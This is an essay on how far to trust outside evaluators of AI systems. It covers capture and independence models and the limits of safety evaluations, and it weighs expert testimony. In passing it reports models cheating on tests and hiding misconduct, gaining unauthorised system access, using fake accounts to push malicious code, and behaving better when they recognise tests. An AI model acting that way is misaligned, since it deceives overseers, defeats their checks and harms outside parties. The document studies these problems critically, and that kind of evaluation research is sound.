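However skilled the evaluator, the factor cannot exceed 1/*c*. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1. The bottom is at least *c*, the chance of capture, because captured evaluators pass dangerous systems however good their tests are. If that chance is one in five, even an evaluator that never made an honest mistake could multiply the odds by at most 5, which would take the reader from 80% to about 95%. Getting her to 99% would require a factor of almost 25, which is possible only if the chance of capture is below about 4%.

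This affects which improvements to an evaluator help most. Suppose again that *c* is 0.2, and that the evaluator improves its tests so much that it misses only one dangerous system in 100 instead of one in ten. For an evaluator known to be honest, that would raise the factor from 9 to 90. With *c* at 0.2, it raises the factor only from 3.3 to 4.4. Halving the chance of capture without changing the tests would raise it slightly more, to 4.8.

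The result depends on what readers can find out about the evaluator as well as on what the evaluator is like, because *c* measures readers' uncertainty. If an entirely honest evaluator cannot show that it is independent, a careful reader will still be 93% confident instead of 97%. The evaluator therefore has a reason to disclose its funding and contracts, even if it is sure that neither affects its work.

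### Adverse reports

In this model, capture does not weaken an adverse report. Captured evaluators never issue one, so any adverse report must come from an honest evaluator. The report multiplies the odds of danger by *d*/*f*, which is 9 for any value of *c*, so a reader who was 80% sure that the system was safe should now be about 31% sure. But capture does make adverse reports rarer. If half of all evaluators are captured, readers see only half the warnings they would see if every evaluator were honest.

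Readers may also suspect an evaluator of being biased towards alarm, perhaps because it sells a rival product or raises money by warning of danger. If there is a one-in-five chance that the evaluator would condemn any system it saw, the factor for an adverse report falls from 9 to 3.3, and the reader's confidence in the system drops from 80% to only about 55%. A favourable report from the same evaluator keeps its full weight. People often give extra weight to a critic who admits that a product is good, or to a company that admits its own product is bad, and the model supports this.

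Knowing which way each evaluator might lean also helps when evaluators disagree. Hardwig held that a layperson who has no way of ranking divided experts must suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis. Suppose that one evaluator reports favourably and another adversely, and that each had a separate one-in-five chance of capture by the developer. If both were certain to be honest, their reports would cancel out and the reader would stay at 80%. With the risk of capture, the adverse report counts for more, and she should fall to about 59%. She can work this out without understanding the technical dispute, provided she has some idea of each evaluator's likely bias.

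### When evaluators agree

A second favourable report can add a lot or very little, depending on what the evaluators have in common. Suppose that each has a one-in-five chance of being captured, independently of the other. Their factors of 3.3 multiply to about 10.8, which raises the reader's confidence from 80% to about 98%.

But perhaps the same developer pays both evaluators and can end their access if it dislikes their findings. In the extreme case, either both are captured or neither is. The combined factor is then only about 4.1, and the reader ends up at about 94%, barely higher than after one report. The second report adds a little because the second evaluator can still catch the first one's honest mistakes, but it gives no evidence against both being captured.

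More reports of this kind can even weaken the evidence. Honest evaluators in the model wrongly flag one safe system in ten, so if ten of them examined a safe system, at least one would probably raise a false alarm. If capture would have affected all ten or none, as it might when the same source pays them all, ten favourable reports should lead the reader to start suspecting capture. The combined factor for the ten reports is about 2.4, lower than for a single report.

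Scientists face a similar problem when their instruments may be faulty. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models what repeated results from such instruments can show. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one behaves like a weighted coin, whatever the truth is. A captured evaluator is like a coin that always lands on "safe". If honest evaluators never made mistakes, a favourable report would multiply the odds that the system is safe by 1/*c*, where *c* is the probability that the evaluator is captured.

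In their model, two matching results from one instrument can, surprisingly, support a hypothesis more than matching results from two separate instruments. Suppose a scientist gives each instrument a 20% chance of being reliable, and unreliable ones return a positive result at random 20% of the time. Two positive results from the same instrument multiply the odds of the hypothesis by about 7.3, while one positive result from each of two instruments multiplies them by only about 5.1. An unreliable instrument would probably follow a positive result with a negative one, so two positives in a row suggest that the instrument is reliable.

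Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faulty sources in science are seldom random. More often they are biased in one direction, for instance because a sponsor wants a certain result, and a biased source gives the same result every time. When he changed the model to reflect this, a second positive result from the same source added nothing. In the example above, the factor for two positive results from one instrument drops from 7.3 to about 2.3, the same as for a single result, while the factor for two separate instruments stays at 5.1. Claveau's version is much closer to the real worry about evaluators with commercial ties, which is that they are biased.

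Claveau illustrates the point with the OPERA experiment, which reported in 2011 that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Other physicists suspected a hidden fault, and he argues that repeating the identical experiment would not have changed their minds. A second group, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos from CERN but its own detector, so its measurement could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. The official explanation was eventually a fault in OPERA's detector. Similarly, two evaluators with the same funder and different tests can expose errors in each other's testing, but not the funder's influence on both.

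Most real evaluators are partly independent, as OPERA and ICARUS were. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, he found that more independence usually strengthened the evidence. The only exceptions were cases where someone began with very little trust in the sources, giving each one an 18% chance or less of being reliable.

Ties other than money also matter. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of several doctors who agree on a diagnosis but all attended the same poor medical course. The doctors may be honest and still share a mistake, and so may evaluators. In the model, two evaluators whose errors are unrelated would give a combined factor of 81, but if they run the same test on the same cases and always make the same errors, the factor stays at 9.

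The content of the agreement matters too. *Testimony*, a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), discusses cases in which several independent witnesses are more convincing because their story is unlikely. If two evaluators who have never spoken both report that a scribe confuses the same two obscure drugs, coincidence is a poor explanation. Agreement on "no serious problems" is less convincing, because captured evaluators would be certain to report that too.

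### Judging the evaluator by its report

Readers can also learn something about an evaluator from its report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is safe and a 20% chance that the evaluator is captured. A favourable report should raise her estimate of the chance that the system is safe to about 58%, and of the chance that the evaluator is captured to about 42%. If a second evaluator with no ties to the first also reports favourably, her estimate of the chance that the first is captured should fall to about 31%.

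People seem to judge a source partly by what it says, as well as judging what it says by how reliable they think the source is. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) supports this idea, and Madsen and colleagues tested it with several sources. People who heard a source support an unlikely claim thought less of the source at first, then more of it as other sources agreed. When they learned that the sources shared a background, such as a school with a poor reputation, they lowered their estimates of reliability again. Readers may therefore be able to allow for a shared tie without doing any algebra, but only if they know about it.

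Judging an evaluator by whether its conclusions seem right can keep a reader from correcting her own mistakes. If she is wrongly confident that a system is safe, and thinks the evaluator might lean towards alarm, she will come to distrust an honest evaluator that reports the system is unsafe. She can guard against this by looking for evidence about the evaluator that doesn't depend on whether she likes its conclusion, such as its contracts or its record on cases where the answer is now known.

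### What the model leaves out

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for a real evaluator. Evidence from auditors in other industries gives some idea of how large *c* might be. The model also simplifies a good deal, sometimes in ways that make favourable reports look stronger than they are.

One assumption is that capture is equally likely whether the system is safe or dangerous, but a developer with something to hide has more reason to pressure its evaluator. If the chance of capture is 10% for a safe system and 30% for a dangerous one, instead of 20% for both, the factor for a favourable report falls from 3.3 to about 2.5, and the factor for an adverse report falls from 9 to 7.

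The model also depends on every report reaching the reader. Suppose a developer privately hires three honest evaluators, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. A dangerous system would get at least one favourable report about 27% of the time, and a safe one almost always would. The published report would then multiply the odds by only 3.7, even though no evaluator was captured. A reader who thought the developer had commissioned only one report would multiply the odds by 9.

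Capture is usually partial, too. An evaluator that depends on a developer might report an obvious disaster but give the developer the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. Its favourable reports would then be good evidence against obvious dangers but not against subtle ones. Real reports also include details of the tests, which can help an expert reader judge how well the evaluator did its work. Captured evaluators may find it harder to fake a detailed report than a short one.

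The model also doesn't determine how confident we need to be before relying on a system. A hospital might accept a 7% chance that a scribe falls short of its standard if doctors check every draft and the hospital can cancel the contract, but 7% would be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Finally, the figure of 0.9 for *d* may be much too high. Honest evaluators can miss dangers because their tests do not cover them, or because the system behaves differently during testing. If an honest evaluator caught only three dangerous systems in ten and wrongly flagged one safe system in ten, its favourable report would multiply the odds that a system is safe by about 1.3. A reader who began 80% confident that the system was safe would reach only 84%, even if she were certain that nobody had captured the evaluator.

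## What can an honest evaluator find out about a model?

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report on AI companies' growing use of outside evaluators, describes questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Better contracts and funding would not resolve the scientific questions. For some of the most serious dangers, nobody has a settled way to work out the detection rate, *d*, of even an honest evaluator.

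### What a clean result means

Suppose an evaluator plays 100 recordings to an AI scribe and finds no serious errors in the notes. The evaluator can truthfully report that result, but to claim that its tests would have revealed serious errors, it needs evidence about the tests, such as whether the recordings included the accents and drug names that usually cause trouble. Even with that evidence, it could not conclude that the scribe is safe to use, because safety also depends on later updates and on what doctors do with the drafts.

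The number of tests also limits what an evaluator can find. If a scribe made a serious error in 1% of consultations, an evaluator who checked 100 consultations would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no serious errors.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. It gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving them does not by itself show that the model reasons like an expert mathematician, because expert reasoning also takes qualities like common sense and adaptability, which the problems may not test.

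OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra show how easily a reader can move from a test result to a broader conclusion. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model OpenAI's most aligned, meaning the one that best follows its developers' and users' intentions. As evidence, OpenAI cited a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when running without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

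That is a large improvement on one test. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its document on the model's safety, and six days later added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, went further, saying its author could not rule out that the model was only pretending to be aligned.

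Evaluators can sometimes test a method for finding problems by trying it on problems they already know about. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and found three incidents. Only later, while gathering material to share with METR, did Anthropic notice that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The new scan found all four incidents again, and no others as serious.

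The scan found all four known incidents again, which is useful evidence, but four is a small sample. A scan that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had left the models connected to the internet by mistake, so the scan might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

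In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

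Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

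These judgements are consistent because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, whatever its aims. METR could therefore accept Anthropic's conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If a later model were both capable of causing a catastrophe and misaligned, Anthropic would be trying to detect the misalignment with the methods that METR doubted.

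Another weakness in Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment is that its reasons may not be independent. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking such misalignment "very unlikely", but says each alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But two of these, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones, could both be wrong if models have been recognising tests and behaving better in them. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

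METR's review offers an expert opinion on Anthropic's argument but no new measurements of the models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different section of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR agrees that the risk is low, but it did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion. Someone who reads only that METR agrees would miss how little its agreement relies on Anthropic's evidence.

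### Measuring what a model can do

If the main reason for reassurance about a model is that its capabilities are limited, evaluators need to measure those capabilities well. METR (2026) had trouble doing so when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. One of its main measures is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time.

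Sol often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
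| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. The uncertainty would be just as great if nobody, including the evaluator's client, had a stake in the answer. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do.

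The tests also have too few hard tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score so well that the tests can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one.

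METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during a test harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026) defines this evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt behaviour accordingly. The worst case is a model that is also capable of deception, and behaves well in the test but differently afterwards.

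Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Recognising a test is not in itself deceptive, since a model could do so and still behave as it otherwise would. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, described experiments in which reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and raising that awareness decreased it. Hobbhahn also reported that signs of awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models.

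The problem has continued in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. This increase makes the model's good results weaker evidence that it would behave well outside evaluations, though it doesn't show that the model would behave badly there.

A favourable report is weaker evidence of safety if some dangerous models recognise the evaluator's tests and behave well during them. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of the dangerous models that do not recognise its tests, and wrongly flags 10% of safe models. If half of all dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, its detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. A reader who was 80% sure that a model was safe would then be about 87% sure after a favourable report, instead of 97%. Nobody knows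 what proportion of dangerous models recognise tests, so the evaluator cannot easily correct for it.

Evaluators can agree that a model behaved well and still disagree about why. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. An improvement that came from better training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that came from the models recognising the test might not.

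Because of this problem, METR found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious misalignment. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

By METR's reasoning, an absence of faults does not always count against a model. Finding fewer faults is a good sign if training removed their causes, and a bad sign if training only taught the model to hide them. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that people who are judged by a measure tend to improve the measure at the expense of what it was meant to track. To tell whether training removed the faults or hid them, an evaluator needs to know how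 the developer trained the model. METR was encouraged that OpenAI refrained from training against Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

In a position paper, Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that AI evaluations should account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They propose using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check the reasoning from test results to claims of safety.

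### Testing only the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then some of the harm may already have happened. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught what it calls the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. The incident, named after the company that hosts AI models and datasets, led OpenAI to build the test on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 0%. Apollo also warns that a misaligned model might interfere with the training of its successor while it is still used only inside the company that built it.

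Apollo stands to gain if developers accept this argument, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. But readers do not have to trust Apollo on the point about timing, because testing a finished model cannot prevent something that happened months earlier. The test could still matter for the public, who will mostly use the finished model, but it cannot replace an examination of the company's earlier work.

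Evaluators could instead test a model repeatedly. UK AISI suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best during training, when the developer adds significant features such as new tools, and when outside advances let users get better results from an existing model. A favourable report would then include a date and a model version, and evaluators would run new tests when either was out of date.

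Apollo Research also proposes that outsiders assess training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, takes skills that developers don't need for building products. Specialists who work with several developers could build up those skills in one place. This only works if many developers take part, since a specialist who sees only one company's training runs has little to compare them with.

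### Why access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see more of their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful. It argues that access gives evaluators only the opportunity to learn something. They also need a question and a method of answering it that could produce an unwelcome answer.

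When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought and answered a questionnaire about the model's risks, but METR still could not produce a robust measurement. METR had much greater access for its November assessment of Anthropic, but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks people talk about auditing and verification as though the science were further along than it is. She writes that researchers have "no settled methods" for finding out if more capable models would work against the people overseeing them. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught their models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also don't usually make structured claims about safety that an outsider could clearly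 verify or refute, so an auditor in the strict sense would have little to audit.

Access still matters. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that outside evaluators lack both the time and the access to test models rigorously. METR says that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models are only getting better at escaping notice. Even with that access, an evaluator may lack a good method for answering the question. When a company announces how much access an evaluator had, readers therefore still need to know what the evaluator was able to work out.

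### Where measurement is firmer

Older scientific methods work well for some questions about AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. In the trial, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Observers could see the outcome for themselves, so the researchers did not have to work out what the models intended. Random assignment made it unlikely that one group was more able than the other. We can also roughly estimate how large an effect a trial like this would detect. Suppose it had two equal groups, and half the novices without AI succeeded. AI help would have to raise that to about 72% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 5% succeeded without AI, the figure would have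 to rise to about 20%. A trial of this size can therefore provide good evidence against a very large benefit but may easily miss a moderate one.

The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025. It does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, and newer models may help novices more. But readers can see these limits without trusting anyone's judgement, and other researchers can repeat the trial with newer models.

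Such a calculation is much harder for misalignment, because nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models to try the tests on. Researchers can train models to have faults and see whether the tests catch them. Anthropic's risk report draws on the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training of this general kind. But a test that catches planted faults may miss faults that arise by accident.

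Better procedures can also make ordinary test scores more credible. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. Even if outsiders believe a score, they still have to decide what it implies about safety.

Evaluations still have some value. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim warns against both ignoring them and trusting them too much. Weak methods undermine favourable reports far more than adverse ones, because an evaluator can find a fault without looking everywhere. For example, METR could report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, even though it could not say how long a task the model could complete.

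## How can non-experts tell which evaluators to believe?

Evaluators cannot always say how good their own tests are, and most readers know far less about testing. Suppose the hospital buyer finds a second report on the same AI scribe, in which another evaluator warns of serious errors where the first found none. She has to decide which evaluator to believe, but she lacks the training to settle the dispute herself.

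In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-experts problem. Socrates raises it in a dialogue by Plato when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Experts can judge each other by comparing answers with their own, but a novice has no answers of her own, or too little confidence in them. Goldman compares her to a juror listening to two witnesses who contradict each other about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

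Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replies that even if she cannot follow an expert's reasons, she may have her own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than another's. He suggests looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, and track records, and at whether other experts agree with them.

### Arguments

Much of a technical report is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice cannot tell whether it is true. For example, few readers could say how METR should have counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating when estimating the model's time horizon. Even a reader who accepts all of an expert's evidence may not know how strongly it supports the conclusion.

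A non-expert can watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more about the subject. Goldman thinks this is reasonable evidence, but he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

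Written exchanges reduce this problem a little, because nobody gets credit for answering quickly. A reader who cannot judge METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk report can still check whether Anthropic responds to them in its next report, though she may not know whether the response is good.

### Agreement and credentials

The buyer could also look for more evaluators and side with the majority. Goldman objects that numbers can mislead. If a guru has 100 followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Suppose expert X already believes a claim, H. The agreement of a second expert, Y, adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false:

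P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

Y can meet this condition without working separately from X. Y might read X's report, look for mistakes and agree only after finding none. Y's agreement would then be some evidence that the report is right, because Y might have caught an error.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady disputes part of this argument. He accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. A dependent opinion might have value because it reflects a choice of whom to follow. If 100 hospitals that are good at choosing evaluators all copy the same one, their choice is some evidence that that evaluator is competent.

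Many AI evaluators move in the same circles and use similar methods, so their agreement is hard to interpret. An outsider cannot tell, for instance, how many signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter reached their view independently. Levy thinks this difficulty is general, because experts have to rely on each other, as a biologist does when she accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and it takes expertise to know when there is too much.

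Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, since a degree or licence means that established experts were satisfied with its holder. But no generally recognised licence exists for evaluating the most advanced AI models. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how models work, but not that she can tell when one is hiding something. Creating a licence would not be enough, because its value would depend on whether the people awarding it knew how to evaluate AI. Goldman cites a critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for the expertise of many mental health professionals despite their abundant credentials.

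### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than her competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap might exist because companies choose to study their more promising drugs. Even so, knowing who paid for a study is useful to a reader who knows nothing else about it.

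A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves, especially to outsiders. AI evaluators could do this even if they took no money from developers, because they all benefit when people think evaluation works.

Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. If an astronomer predicts that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, most people today cannot tell whether she is right, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A novice can therefore check an expert's past predictions without becoming an expert. The novice can then give some credit to people whom the proven expert has trained or recommended.

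An evaluator of AI scribes could build such a record quickly by predicting how often a product will name the wrong drug, because hospitals could count the errors over the next few months. Predictions about catastrophes are much harder to score. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the first is right and 60% if the second is. After ten such years, a reader who initially thought both equally likely to be right should be only about 60% confident in the first.

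Evaluators of advanced models can still make smaller predictions, such as how often a new model will cheat on tasks nobody has tried yet. Readers can also see whether later investigators find serious problems that an evaluator missed. These records are useful, though less so for questions about rare disasters.

### How easy is it to check an expert?

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. In her view, laypeople should check whether each scientist has relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to criticism, and then whether the scientists who pass these tests agree.

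Her scale of expertise runs from laypeople to leaders of the field, with active researchers well above people with a doctorate in another subject. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and misleading use of statistics. Her test of responsiveness requires no technical knowledge. In her example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

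Anderson applied her criteria to climate change, using little more than Google and Wikipedia. She found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also looked at the Oregon Petition, which claimed 31,072 signatures from people who rejected the consensus. Fewer than 3,700 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher.

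Climate science is an easier case because the field is large and mature and its researchers publish in peer-reviewed journals. Much of the work on evaluating AI appears in company documents and online posts, so a lack of journal articles is weak evidence about an evaluator's quality. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree, but the hospital buyer has to sign the contract or turn it down.

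Credentials can also fail because they help people tell scientists from cranks but not choose between well-qualified scientists from different disciplines. Melissa Lane raised this objection, and Bennett (2022) endorses it in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*. For example, a doctor and a computer scientist with excellent credentials could disagree about whether a scribe is ready for use.

The tests of honesty and responsiveness carry over better to AI. The buyer can ask an evaluator which cases it used and how it would answer its critics. If it refuses to answer without giving a good reason, she learns something about the evaluator, even if she could not have judged the answer.

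### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why some fields are harder to check than others. He points out that anyone can test a supposed axe-throwing expert by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. Most people cannot judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky, so they have reason to trust the profession and its licences. Outsiders have no such test for particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work.

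Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can use and no link to another field that has one. Only people with some expertise in such a field can recognise it in others. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. He also suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was nearly one, because outsiders found it so hard to check.

Some questions about AI are easy to check. A doctor who was at the consultation can see whether the AI scribe named the right drug. Tests for hidden misalignment are much harder for outsiders to check, because a good test and a worthless one can both find no problems, and an outsider can't easily tell which kind was used. Still, people in other fields can check parts of this work. A statistician can notice that a sample is too small without knowing much about AI, and a security specialist can judge whether a model really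 broke into a computer.

Even in subjects where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, experts are still useful, but mostly to people who already know something about the subject. In one of Nguyen's examples, an academic adviser keeps offering new arguments that her student recognises as better than his own, so he has reason to think she knows more than he does. A hospital's technical staff might recognise a good evaluator in the same way.

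People who start out badly wrong may choose experts who share their mistakes and then grow more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. The same problem makes it hard to agree on an official list of experts. A reader already convinced that AI is very dangerous may be most impressed by evaluators who agree, while a reader who considers the danger hype may see those evaluators as cranks.

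Levy is pessimistic about checklists. He accepts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria are sensible and that people use them, but he argues that people can only use them to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply the criteria badly. He is probably right that no checklist can help a person who trusts nobody reliable, but the hospital buyer is in a better position. She has worked with doctors and statisticians whose judgement she has seen tested, and she can ask them about the evaluators.

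### Believing an evaluator and following its advice

A reader can believe everything an evaluator reports and still have good reason not to do what it recommends. Bennett distinguishes epistemic trust, believing something because a person says so, from recommendation trust, believing that one should do something because a person advises it. In his example, a doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy to a woman with breast cancer. She believes what the doctor tells her about the disease and the treatments, but she has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she may think the doctor has underestimated how much returning to work matters to her.

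To trust his recommendation, she needs reason to think that he understands what she values and has taken it into account, even if he does not share her values. Bennett makes a similar point about the Covid-19 pandemic. People could accept the scientists' forecasts and still worry that the advice to work from home suited office workers better than people in service jobs.

Supply Ontario's list of approved scribes was in effect a recommendation based on the agency's priorities, which put a domestic presence in Ontario well above accurate notes. A clinic that cared more about accuracy could believe every score the agency awarded and still reject the list. Similarly, someone who accepts METR's best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models is low still has to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

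Bennett concludes that Anderson's tests of honesty and responsiveness work for recommendations as well as for facts, but that expertise and consensus are less reliable guides for recommendations. A scientist can know a lot about viruses without understanding other people's priorities. When experts from similar backgrounds agree about what to do, outsiders may even suspect that the experts understand only the needs of people like themselves. AI evaluators could face the same suspicion if they all recommend the same policy.

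### How people judge in practice

Few readers do these checks. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw on earlier research to argue that people often judge AI systems by surface cues and mental shortcuts, especially when they lack the time or ability to look more closely. They cite a survey of 2,500 people about websites, in which people mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. Because a dishonest company can copy such cues, Liao and Sundar recommend using cues that are expensive to produce.

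People also judge experts by whether they like the experts' conclusions. Anderson describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who showed people photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert said that global warming posed a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him trustworthy and knowledgeable, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same experts, with the same credentials, said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86% respectively.

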